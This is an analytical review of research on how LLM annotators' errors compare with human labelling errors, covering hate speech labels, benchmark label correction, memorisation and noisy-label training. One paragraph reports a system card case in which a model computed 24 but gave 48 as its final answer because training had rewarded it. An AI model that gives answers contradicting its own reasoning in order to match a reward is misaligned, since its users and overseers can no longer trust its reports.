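Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to track this similarity. It uses the formula for error consistency but changes what counts as agreement. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked one according to its probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If the models give the correct answer average probabilities of a and b, and each question has m options, then

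expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Take the earlier example of two annotators who each label 1,000 items with 80% accuracy and are both wrong on 100 of them. Suppose there are four options and each annotator is certain of every answer. Error consistency is 0.375 whichever wrong options they choose, but CAPA depends on the choice:

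| When both are wrong, they choose the same option | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| One third of the time (chance) | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| Never | 0.375 | 0.13 |

CAPA still rises when two models merely get the same questions wrong, as the middle row shows, so a high value doesn't prove that they tend to give the same wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

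Confidence could explain part of the rise in CAPA. Two identical models that choose the correct option on half of a set of four-option questions have a CAPA of 1 if they put all their probability on the option they choose, but 0.33 if they put 70% on it and 10% on each of the others. If better models are more confident, CAPA could rise even though their answers overlap no more than before. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern just by counting matching wrong answers.

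More recent models fit the trend on a labelling task. Among the LLM judges that Hossain and colleagues compared, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93% accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models. The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller one was only 0.07, so an LLM's errors can correlate with those of its peers but be almost unrelated to those of weaker models.

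Wrong reference labels could produce much of this pattern, as they did in Bradley's most extreme cases. Suppose 5% of the reference labels are wrong, and two models each make real, independent errors on 3% of items. Where the label is wrong, both models will usually answer correctly and be marked wrong. They would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59 and 8 times as many shared errors as expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight models. But those models already disagreed with over a third of the labels, so a few wrong labels affect their correlation much less than they would for models that are 92% accurate.

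Wrong labels may not have caused this correlation, and they are unlikely to explain every case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, including simple ones such as whether 61 is smaller than 72. They used small classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Combining families did little to prevent shared mistakes. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families.

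Kelly and colleagues also found that models tend to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of four nearly identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The models failed only 11 times on the other three versions combined.

### Comparing the similarity with people's

Säuberli and colleagues compared the probability that each LLM gave to the correct answer with the share of students who answered the same question correctly. They found the models "much more similar to each other than to humans". Even on the set of questions where the models resembled students most, their correlations with students were only 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were more confident when the question was harder for the children.

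*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but on different questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who sensibly gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction.

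Säuberli and colleagues had only totals for each question, so they couldn't check how similar individual students' answers were to each other. Studdiford and Lupyan had individual answers, and their results are more favourable to LLMs. In 15 of the 22 combinations of category and format, Gemma 4 12B's answers correlated with individual people's answers as well as people's answers correlated with each other. Whether LLMs differ from people more than people differ from each other may therefore depend on the task and the LLM. Gemma was the closest match to people among 46 LLMs, and its accuracy was only 61%.

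## Group bias and over-flagging in hate speech labels

People disagree about what counts as hateful, so a single disputed label is weak evidence of a mistake. But researchers can check whether an annotator's errors lean in one direction. Two kinds of systematic error are common in hate speech labeling.

Group bias is error tied to the group a text mentions or the dialect it uses. An annotator shows this bias if they call a remark offensive in African American English but accept the same remark in standard English. Overgeneralisation means applying a label beyond its definition because of a surface cue, such as a slur or a metaphor. An annotator who marks every post containing a slur as hateful will wrongly flag posts by people reporting insults they received. Overgeneralisation also occurs in other tasks. GPT-3.5 has marked too many phrases in news text as names, and GPT-4o-mini's "Middle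 East" label for a book on Islam may be another example.

### Group bias in people

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Annotators who knew that a tweet was in this dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some of the original labels were wrong because annotators misread the dialect.

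Sap and colleagues report that models trained on these labels acquired the bias, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive as they were other tweets. That figure describes the models, so it doesn't measure how biased the annotators were. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five.

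### Do simulated annotators share the biases of real ones?

Human bias also depends on who is labelling. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) studied about 136,000 labels that some 8,000 crowd workers had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The labels were "hate", "not hate" or "maybe", and most workers had also given personal details such as their age, gender, race, religion and politics. The dataset also records which group each post targets.

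For each pairing of an annotator group with a target group, such as atheists labelling posts about Muslims, the researchers compared the group's labels with other workers' labels for the same posts. They calculated two measures:

intensity = (more − less) / (more + less)

prevalence = (more + less) / all comparisons

Here "more" is the number of comparisons in which the group chose the more hateful label, and "less" is the number in which it chose the less hateful one. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, older workers chose the same label as younger ones 70 times, a more hateful label 24 times and a less hateful one 6 times. Prevalence is 30/100 = 0.30 and intensity is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6, so the two groups usually agree, but when they disagree, the older workers usually choose the more hateful label.

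People's labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 pairings. Teenagers and young adults generally labelled less hate than other workers, and middle-aged and older people labelled more. Workers were only slightly inclined to see more hate in posts about their own group. Of 16 significant differences of this kind, ten were in that direction and six in the other.

Giorgi and colleagues then had Solar, an open-weight model with about 10 billion parameters, relabel the whole dataset. For each label, they prompted Solar to impersonate an annotator with the original worker's characteristics. Solar's labels differed significantly in only 65 pairings.

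People's labels also differed significantly in 36 of Solar's 65 pairings. About 30 would have matched by chance, because people differed in 46% of all pairings. Among the 36, the intensity of Solar's bias had almost no correlation with the intensity of people's (−0.105). Three other small models gave similar results, with correlations between −0.137 and 0.108. Solar's prevalence figures did correlate with people's, at 0.49, so its personas tended to disagree more often in pairings where people did, even though their disagreements didn't follow the same direction.

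The comparison probably exaggerates how much less biased Solar is than the human annotators. Each person labelled about 17 posts, but the significance test treats labels as independent, so a few unusual people could make a small group, such as the 37 Hindu or 60 Mormon annotators, look biased. Solar's labels don't have this variation between individuals because one model plays all the roles.

There is also no reference label, so a difference between groups isn't necessarily an error. Transgender women labelled more hate in posts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people than other workers did, and they may have recognised insults that others missed. Without a reference label, the measures can't show whether people as a whole flag too much or too little hate against a given group.

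The study is therefore good evidence that telling a small model to adopt an identity doesn't reproduce differences between real annotators. It is weaker evidence about the errors an LLM makes when asked only to label correctly. An LLM without a persona might still share a bias that most annotators have, such as the one against African American English.

### A benchmark that wants identity to make no difference

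Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, also gave LLMs identities, but counted any effect on the labels as a failure. They tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on 5,000 Bangla comments, which three graduate students had sorted into five kinds of harmful speech and "not hateful". The researchers changed only the annotator's identity in the prompt, for example from "Female" to "Not Female", and measured how many labels changed.

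The share ranged from 0.64% for the smallest Llama model with that pair of identities to 31.45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with "Journalist" and "Not Journalist". Some of these changes could be random, because the score doesn't subtract the changes that would occur from repeating the same prompt.

A model's labels could be unaffected by the identity in the prompt and still be inaccurate. With the "Female" prompt, the smallest Llama model's agreement with the students' labels was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B changed 2.8% of its labels and had a kappa of 0.75.

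The Bangla benchmark counted a model as a "human-like annotator" only if it changed no more than 5% of its labels in response to an assigned identity, agreed closely with the human labels and gave similar reasons, among other requirements. None of the 17 models qualified. The 5% limit is an odd test of human likeness, since Giorgi and colleagues found that real annotators' labels often vary with their identity. A model whose labels never changed with its assigned identity would meet this limit but fail to simulate a diverse crowd.

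Hasan and colleagues show that an arbitrary detail in a prompt can change many labels, but not that the changes resemble human bias. They didn't measure how labels differed between groups of human annotators. They also didn't swap the group that a comment insults, which would have tested for group bias more directly.

### Over-flagging of comments about immigration

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on overgeneralisation. The researchers collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used an LLM to select 25,974 about immigration. Annotators had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, which often use the same words.

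Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the comments. They judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered the same two questions using the same guidelines. The researchers also tried GPT-5.2 with a single question and Qwen3.5 with its reasoning turned off.

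With only two possible labels, the flagging rates and the agreement rate are enough to work out how many comments only the LLM or only the people flagged. These are the results for the 5,000 comments, of which people flagged 22.8%:

| LLM and prompt | Flagged by LLM | By LLM only | By people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 21% | 3% |
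| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 38.9% | 20% | 4% |

All four flagged more comments than people did, though the sample exaggerates the gap. Hakimi and colleagues chose the sample so that GPT-5.2 with one question had flagged 40% of its comments, whereas it had flagged 30% of the full set. Including a larger share of comments that an LLM has flagged also includes more of its false alarms.

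An independent expert's labels suggest that Qwen3.5's over-flagging was real. The expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88% and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, the model sometimes treated vague comments as being about immigrants and restrictive views on policy as insults to them.

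The gap was largest for comments about border control. People flagged 17 of the 51 they labelled, while each of the four LLM setups flagged between 40 and 49. With the single question, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged a comment that asked "Who caused this in 2015?", a complaint about the politicians who had let refugees in. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that a negative tone and words about borders trigger the label, whoever the comment criticises.

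The guidelines probably explain some of the false alarms. They list demands for stricter borders as one way of portraying immigrants negatively, so an LLM that flags such a demand is following the written rule. The crowd workers read the same guidelines but may have applied them more loosely. They also often disagreed with each other, with pairs of workers giving the same label only 61% of the time on the 13 border comments that several workers labelled. But the question about 2015 isn't a demand for stricter borders, so the guidelines can't explain every false alarm.

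GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant when it answered one question and 34% when it answered two, close to people's 33%. Hakimi and colleagues argue that the single question let the model rely on immigration words and a negative tone to label comments anti-immigrant, and that separate questions prevented this. However, the two prompts also defined the label differently. The single-question definition included opposition to "immigration policies", so when GPT-5.2 flagged criticism of policy, it was often following the prompt's definition. Some of this over-flagging therefore wasn't overgeneralisation.

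At least one person over-flagged in a similar way. The strictest of the six workers flagged 65% of the welfare comments they labelled, while the other five flagged between 18% and 33%. But this worker also flagged unusually many comments about Ukrainians, which GPT-5.2 with one question did not.

Asking GPT-5.2 two questions instead of one brought its flagging rate for comments about Islam close to people's but made its individual labels less like theirs, at least in this small sample. With two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 24 of 38 comments and people flagged 25, but the two agreed on only 19. Two annotators who flagged comments at random at those rates would agree on about 20. With one question, GPT-5.2 flagged too many comments but agreed with people on 26.

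### The errors of classifiers trained on these labels

Hakimi and colleagues also trained four kinds of small text classifier on either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from an LLM that had answered two questions. They tested the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled, using the majority label as the reference.

| Source of training labels | False positives per false negative (mean) | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
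|---|---|---|
| People | 2.13 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.15 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.23 | 21–39% |

A false positive is a comment that the classifier flagged and the majority did not. A false negative is the reverse. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had almost the same balance of false positives and false negatives as those trained on human labels, while those trained on Qwen3.5's labels over-flagged more.

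These are errors of trained classifiers, and they can differ a lot from errors in the labels. Classifiers trained on people's labels still produced twice as many false positives as false negatives, probably in part because the training method gave extra weight to the rarer anti-immigrant class. In the 5,000 comments, Qwen3.5's own labels had four to five false positives per false negative, a more lopsided ratio than that of the classifiers trained on them. So the matching ratio doesn't show that GPT-5.2 and people made the same labelling mistakes.

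This difference in confidence would cause moderators to miss more errors from a classifier trained on LLM labels, because they often review only the decisions a classifier is unsure about. The difference may arise because a single LLM labels more consistently than six people with different standards. But the classifiers trained on LLM labels also had more than six times as much data, which could have made them more confident regardless of who labelled it. Hakimi and colleagues would need to compare confidence at the same number of labels to separate these explanations.

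### Retreating to the default label

LLMs can also make the opposite error. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the same comments. The table shows how many comments received each label.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
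|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |

On average, the chatbots called 14 comments hateful, fewer than a third as many as people did. Pramanik and colleagues report that the chatbots missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. These rates are doubtful because they match ratios in the text that disagree with the paper's table of counts. But even if people had also flagged every comment the chatbots flagged, the counts show that the chatbots missed, on average, at least 70% of the hateful comments and 61% of the sarcastic ones.

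Pramanik and colleagues call this "instruction-induced label collapse". Under the guidelines, annotators had to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when a comment was highly ambiguous or lacked context. The researchers say that people and chatbots had the same instructions, but the chatbots' prompt also included an instruction to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". This gave the chatbots an extra reason to choose the default labels, so the study can't show how they would have behaved with the human instructions alone. Each chatbot also received a file of comments and had to return it labelled, which may have encouraged quick default answers.

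The researchers attribute the collapse to the instructions rather than to any particular model, but Claude is a clear exception. It found nearly as many sarcastic comments as people did and labelled more than twice as many comments negative as they did, while the same instructions led the other three chatbots to under-report negative sentiment.

Agreement between the chatbots hid the problem. They unanimously answered "No" to sarcasm on about 96% of the comments that all four labelled, but never all called the same comment sarcastic. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was −0.001.

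Classifiers trained on the chatbots' labels also tended to choose "No". BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model, had an average F1 of 0.48 across the hateful and non-hateful classes when scored against people's labels for the 500 comments. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about the same.

A default rule doesn't always make an LLM too cautious about flagging. In the TikTok study, the single-question prompt told GPT-5.2 to choose "not anti-immigrant" whenever a comment was ambiguous or sarcastic, but the model still flagged far more comments than people did. The two studies used different models, languages and definitions, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the direction of the error. Someone who wants an LLM to imitate human mistakes in hate speech labels can't assume it will err in the same direction as people.

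## Human labelling errors that LLMs catch

LLMs find many human labelling mistakes. This is the clearest evidence that they don't fully reproduce human errors, because an LLM that repeated every mistake would agree with each wrong label. It is much weaker evidence of how many errors LLMs share with people.

### Rechecking the labels that LLMs dispute

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) studied four datasets whose labels record whether a short text is factually consistent with a source. The study used 160 items from each dataset, 640 in total.

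GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each labelled every item using four different prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities that the eight model-prompt combinations gave to each label. The label with the higher average became the ensemble's answer, and that average was its confidence.

Whenever the ensemble disagreed with the published label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either answer. They agreed on 76% of items before discussing their differences and on 93% after. In one case, the source said that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The published label was "inconsistent". The ensemble chose "consistent" with 98% confidence, and the two researchers chose the same label.

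| Dataset | Type of text | Ensemble disputed the label | Experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between 6% and 21% of the sampled labels were wrong. The samples are small, and the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for the full datasets range from 3.0% to 15.8%. Some of these errors also aren't ordinary annotation mistakes, because most of VitaminC's labels come from people writing claims to fit a label, and some of its items are synthetic.

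The percentages imply that the ensemble disputed about 182 human labels, of which about 84, slightly under half, were wrong. But when the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels it disputed were human errors.

Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern in SummEval, a dataset in which both crowd workers and experts rated summaries from 1 to 5. When the LLMs' rating differed from the crowd's by more than one point, the experts' rating was usually closer to the LLMs' than to the crowd's.

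They also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the 640 items, with three workers per item. The workers agreed with each other barely more than chance (κ = 0.07), and their majority labels were close to random when compared with the corrected labels. The workers called 76% of the texts consistent, apparently because they often overlooked inconsistencies. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 would reproduce these workers' labels poorly.

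### The errors nobody inspected

The disputes show who was wrong when the ensemble and the published label differed. The remaining items fall into two groups that look identical:

| | Ensemble right | Ensemble wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Published label right** | Labels agree | About 98 items, where experts sided with the published label |
| **Published label wrong** | About 84 items, where experts sided with the ensemble | Labels agree, so **never inspected** |

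Replacing the published labels with the ensemble's would fix about 84 known errors and introduce about 98 others. The error rate would hardly change, but many of the errors would be on different items.

The bottom-right cell contains the shared mistakes, which look like agreement because there are only two labels. Nahum and colleagues kept the published label for all of the roughly 458 items on which the ensemble agreed with it. They describe no expert check of a random sample of these agreements. (They do report expert agreement for 222 items, about 40 more than the disputes implied by their percentages, but don't explain the difference.)

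The size of this cell matters a lot. Here is what different numbers of shared errors would imply, using error consistency (κ) between the published labels and the ensemble:

| Shared errors in the hidden cell | Published labels that are wrong | Human errors the ensemble repeated | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0% | −0.16 |
| 19 | 16% | 18% | 0.00 |
| 60 | 23% | 42% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 29% | 54% | 0.32 |

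The researchers kept the published label whenever the ensemble agreed with it, so they in effect assumed the top row, where the ensemble shares no errors with the human annotators. Even if the errors were independent, about 19 would be shared. Zero is hard to believe, because people and LLMs tend to have trouble with the same texts. The ensemble avoided at least 84 human errors, so the study rules out full reproduction, but it can't distinguish a small overlap from a large one.

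Experts could settle this by relabelling 100 randomly chosen agreements. If four were wrong, there would be about 18 shared errors in total, roughly what we'd expect by chance. If 13 were wrong, there would be about 60.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts reviewed 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, whether or not any model had disputed the official answer, so the review could find wrong answers that every LLM agreed with. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

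### What correcting the labels changes

Correcting the labels raised the LLMs' measured performance considerably. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first among nine models. Many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the published labels.

The correction method itself produced some of this improvement, because the researchers changed a label only if the ensemble had disagreed with it, and GPT-4 supplied half of the ensemble's answers. But measured accuracy also rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for Llama 3 and two versions of Mistral, which weren't in the ensemble. All these scores still count a model's answer as correct when it matches a wrong label.

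DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on other items with their published labels, fell from second to eighth. Too many of the published labels were "inconsistent", and the classifier seems to have learned this human bias from them, whereas the LLMs had received only instructions. Among the items whose labels the experts corrected, 58% were actually consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 labelled only 36% as consistent.

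Nahum and colleagues also corrected training labels. They had no expert labels for the training items, so they used the ensemble's confidence to decide which labels to remove or flip. This improved a classifier's ROC AUC, a measure of how well it ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, by up to 4%. Flipping worked better than removal when the ensemble was very confident. Changing the same number of labels at random gave no such benefit, so the ensemble must have been finding labels that harmed the classifier.

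### Memorised wrong labels

All four datasets were public, so the LLMs may have seen their labels in training. Nahum and colleagues didn't test for this, but they point out that memorising the labels would make it harder for an LLM to detect errors in them. If that happened, their count of human errors would be too low, and the hidden cell would contain more errors shared by humans and LLMs.

A memorised wrong answer can override a model's own correct working. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, but for which the model received a higher reward during training if it answered 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but gave 48 as its final answer. Researchers traced the "48" to an internal feature that was already active while the model processed the question, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. However, rewarding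 a particular answer during training influences a model much more than a label somewhere in a large collection of web text does.

Evidence from public benchmarks is less direct. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a behavioural test flagged an average of 72.5% of sampled MMLU questions as memorised across six leading models. But a model that has memorised a question won't necessarily repeat a wrong answer to it.

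Gema and colleagues found that models usually matched the official answer less often on flawed questions than on sound ones, as we'd expect if they were answering from knowledge. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched it as often or more often on the flawed questions, which the researchers see as possible evidence of memorisation. There are other explanations, though. For example, the law questions are based on American law but don't specify it, and an LLM that assumes American law will match the official answer even if it has never seen the question.

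*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used answers from 114 models to flag items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the published answer. On preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong labels, which is suspicious because similar models agreed with 38%.

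The model may have memorised the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the developers hadn't released the training data. Also, many of the wrong labels came from automatic rules, so a model that repeats them isn't necessarily repeating human mistakes.

Land and Bikel also report that only 3% of unflagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 81% of flagged ones. GPT-5.4 made these judgements, so the 3% figure leaves out any errors that it shares with the published labels and doesn't show that such errors are rare.

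### A test on corrected labels

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) argues that memorisation doesn't explain the high scores of recent LLMs. The task is to choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious labels from a public benchmark of 4,917, without being told the published sense. The researchers changed a label when at least two lexicographers agreed on a different sense, which happened 211 times.

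GPT-5.5's higher score on the revised labels is weak evidence that it had not memorised the old ones. A model that had memorised the old labels should lose points when they change, whereas 190 of GPT-5.5's answers went from wrong to right and five went from right to wrong. But the researchers had sent a label for review only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed it, which almost guaranteed a gain. If GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, that label would probably never have reached the lexicographers.

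Claude Fable 5 offers a fairer test because it was not used to choose the items. It gave the old, wrong label for 17 of the 211 items (8%), while ConSeC, an older system trained on human sense labels, did so for 79 (37%). As with DeBERTa-v3, the system that learned the task from human labels repeated many more human errors than the LLM did. The 8% may still be too low, because LLMs often make the same mistakes as each other, and any wrong label that both GPT-5.5 and Claude accepted is missing from the 211.

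In one corrected item, the human annotators and the models had made the same mistake. In the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", the published label for "negotiation" was the sense of a discussion intended to produce an agreement. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude chose the same sense in the main test, but all three lexicographers chose the activity or business of negotiating. The distinction is so fine that many readers might accept both senses, but under the benchmark's rules the first was wrong. The error was found only because most of the GPT-5.5 versions used for screening had disagreed with the label.

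Philippov and colleagues had models from five other families check the 4,554 labels that nobody reviewed. All five disputed the same label in only 16 cases. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't give a human-verified error rate, which would require lexicographers to review a random sample.

### When a disputed label may be defensible

Errors are harder to recognise when more than one label can be right. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators often have good reasons to choose different labels for the same example, so when an LLM's label differs from the human one, both may be reasonable.

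*VariErr NLI* identifies labelling errors by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. Four experts labelled 500 items and explained each label. They later saw everyone's explanations and judged whether each one supported its label. A label counted as an error if none of the experts who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. About 15% of the labels were errors by this definition.

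In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) gave four open-weight LLMs the same two jobs. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supported its label. If every explanation for a label scored below a threshold, the label counted as an error.

The LLMs explained nearly all three possible labels for each item, while the experts together had chosen an average of 1.76. After the second round, the experts' average fell to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B still accepted about 2.3 labels per item, even when it could compare explanations from all four models.

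Zuo and colleagues report that the LLMs confirmed most of the labels the experts had confirmed. This is weak evidence that the LLMs and experts judge labels similarly, because a model that randomly accepted an average of 2.3 of the three labels would confirm more than three-quarters of the expert-confirmed labels.

Their comparison of the rejected labels is more informative. They ranked labels by the LLMs' scores and counted how many of the 100 lowest-scoring ones the experts had also rejected. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 31, against about 15 expected by chance. The other combinations of model and prompt got between 12 and 26. LLMs and experts agree somewhat about which labels are errors, but far too little for one to replace the other.

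Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing these errors improved training. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict how 100 crowd workers divided their answers among the three labels on other items. Besides F1, the table gives KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted division was from the crowd's (lower is better).

| Training labels | F1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
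| All of the experts' original labels | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Without labels the experts rejected | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without labels Llama 3.3 70B rejected | 0.676 | 0.181 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that removing the errors LLMs detect is more useful than removing the errors humans detect. The F1 scores support this, although removing the labels the LLM rejected made the predicted division slightly worse than keeping all the labels.

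The result doesn't show that the LLM was better at recognising errors, because the reference answers came from crowd workers who were never asked to reconsider them. If those workers had made some of the mistakes that the experts later withdrew, keeping those mistakes in the training data would help RoBERTa predict their answers.

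## Training on human errors and on LLM errors

Someone testing a training method doesn't need an LLM to repeat every human mistake. They need LLM errors that affect the trained model as human errors would. With the same share of wrong labels, LLM errors can replace human ones in such a test if they:

- harm the trained model by a similar amount
- lead it to make mistakes in similar places, for instance on the same classes
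- put methods for handling noisy labels in the same order

Passing one part of the test doesn't guarantee passing the others. The TikTok classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels matched those trained on human labels in their balance of errors but not their confidence. The BeGIN and SiDyP experiments can't show whether LLM errors pass any part, because neither includes human labels for the same items.

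### Six flawed versions of the same sentences

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) provides the kind of data this test needs. The task is named entity recognition, in which an annotator marks each named entity in a text and classifies it as a person, location, organisation or something else, such as an event. The training set contains 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-03, a standard collection of news articles. The reference labels, which mark 9,685 entities, come from a corrected edition of that dataset.

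The benchmark pairs these sentences with six sets of flawed labels. The first is the original expert labelling. The next two come from 47 crowd workers. One uses their majority vote, and the other, a "best case" version, uses the correct label whenever at least one worker gave it. A program produced the fourth set by looking up names in Wikidata and other lists. The fifth combines the votes of 16 rules and older models, and the sixth comes from GPT-3.5.

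The noise rate is 100% minus F1, where

F1 = 2 × correct entities / (entities marked + true entities)

The crowd's majority vote marked 7,188 entities, of which 5,352 were correct. F1 was therefore 2 × 5,352 / (7,188 + 9,685) = 63.4%, and the noise rate was 36.6%. The last four columns break down each source's errors.

| Source of labels | Noise rate | Missed entity | Not an entity | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
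|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Crowd, best case | 15.3% | 59.6% | 8.7% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 61.9% | 10.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Name lists | 31.3% | 65.4% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| Rules and older models | 40.4% | 17.4% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 22.5% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 3.7% |

Crowd workers' most common error was to miss entities. Experts usually found them but sometimes chose the wrong type. GPT-3.5 most often erred by labelling ordinary words as entities. It labelled more entities correctly than the crowd's vote did (5,726 against 5,352), but its noise rate was higher because it marked 11,349 entities, far more than the text contained.

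The program with the name lists came closest to the crowd's mix of errors. It misses names that aren't on its lists, while a tired crowd worker may overlook a famous name, so the two could easily have missed different entities. The crowd labels came from an earlier study, so the workers and GPT-3.5 had different instructions, which may explain part of the difference between them.

### Why the true confusion matrix isn't enough

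If a researcher only needs realistic label noise, a simulation might be enough. Merdjanovska and colleagues generated class-dependent noise from the true confusion matrix, which they calculated word by word for each flawed version, giving their simulation an advantage that nobody has in practice.

They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than GPT-3.5, on each version and tested it on clean labels. Training on the reference labels gave an F1 of 94.0.

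| Source of errors | Real errors | Simulated from the matrix | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd, best case | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Name lists | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Rules and older models | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Models scored an average of 2.5 points higher with the simulated errors than with the real ones. The gap was 1.8 points for the crowd's majority vote and 6.0 for GPT-3.5, and only with the rule-based labels were scores higher for the real errors. Uniform noise was far easier to learn from than the real errors, with scores averaging 17 points higher. The simulation was most misleading about experts, whose real errors lowered scores by 4.2 points while the simulated ones lowered them by only 0.3.

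The matrix records how often a label changes but not on which words. In one sentence, the crowd labelled "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation labelled "Grand Prix" as one. In another, the crowd missed "Olympic", while the simulation removed the label from "Zurich". As with the complaints phrased as questions, a model can learn mistakes that recur on similar words and ignore scattered ones.

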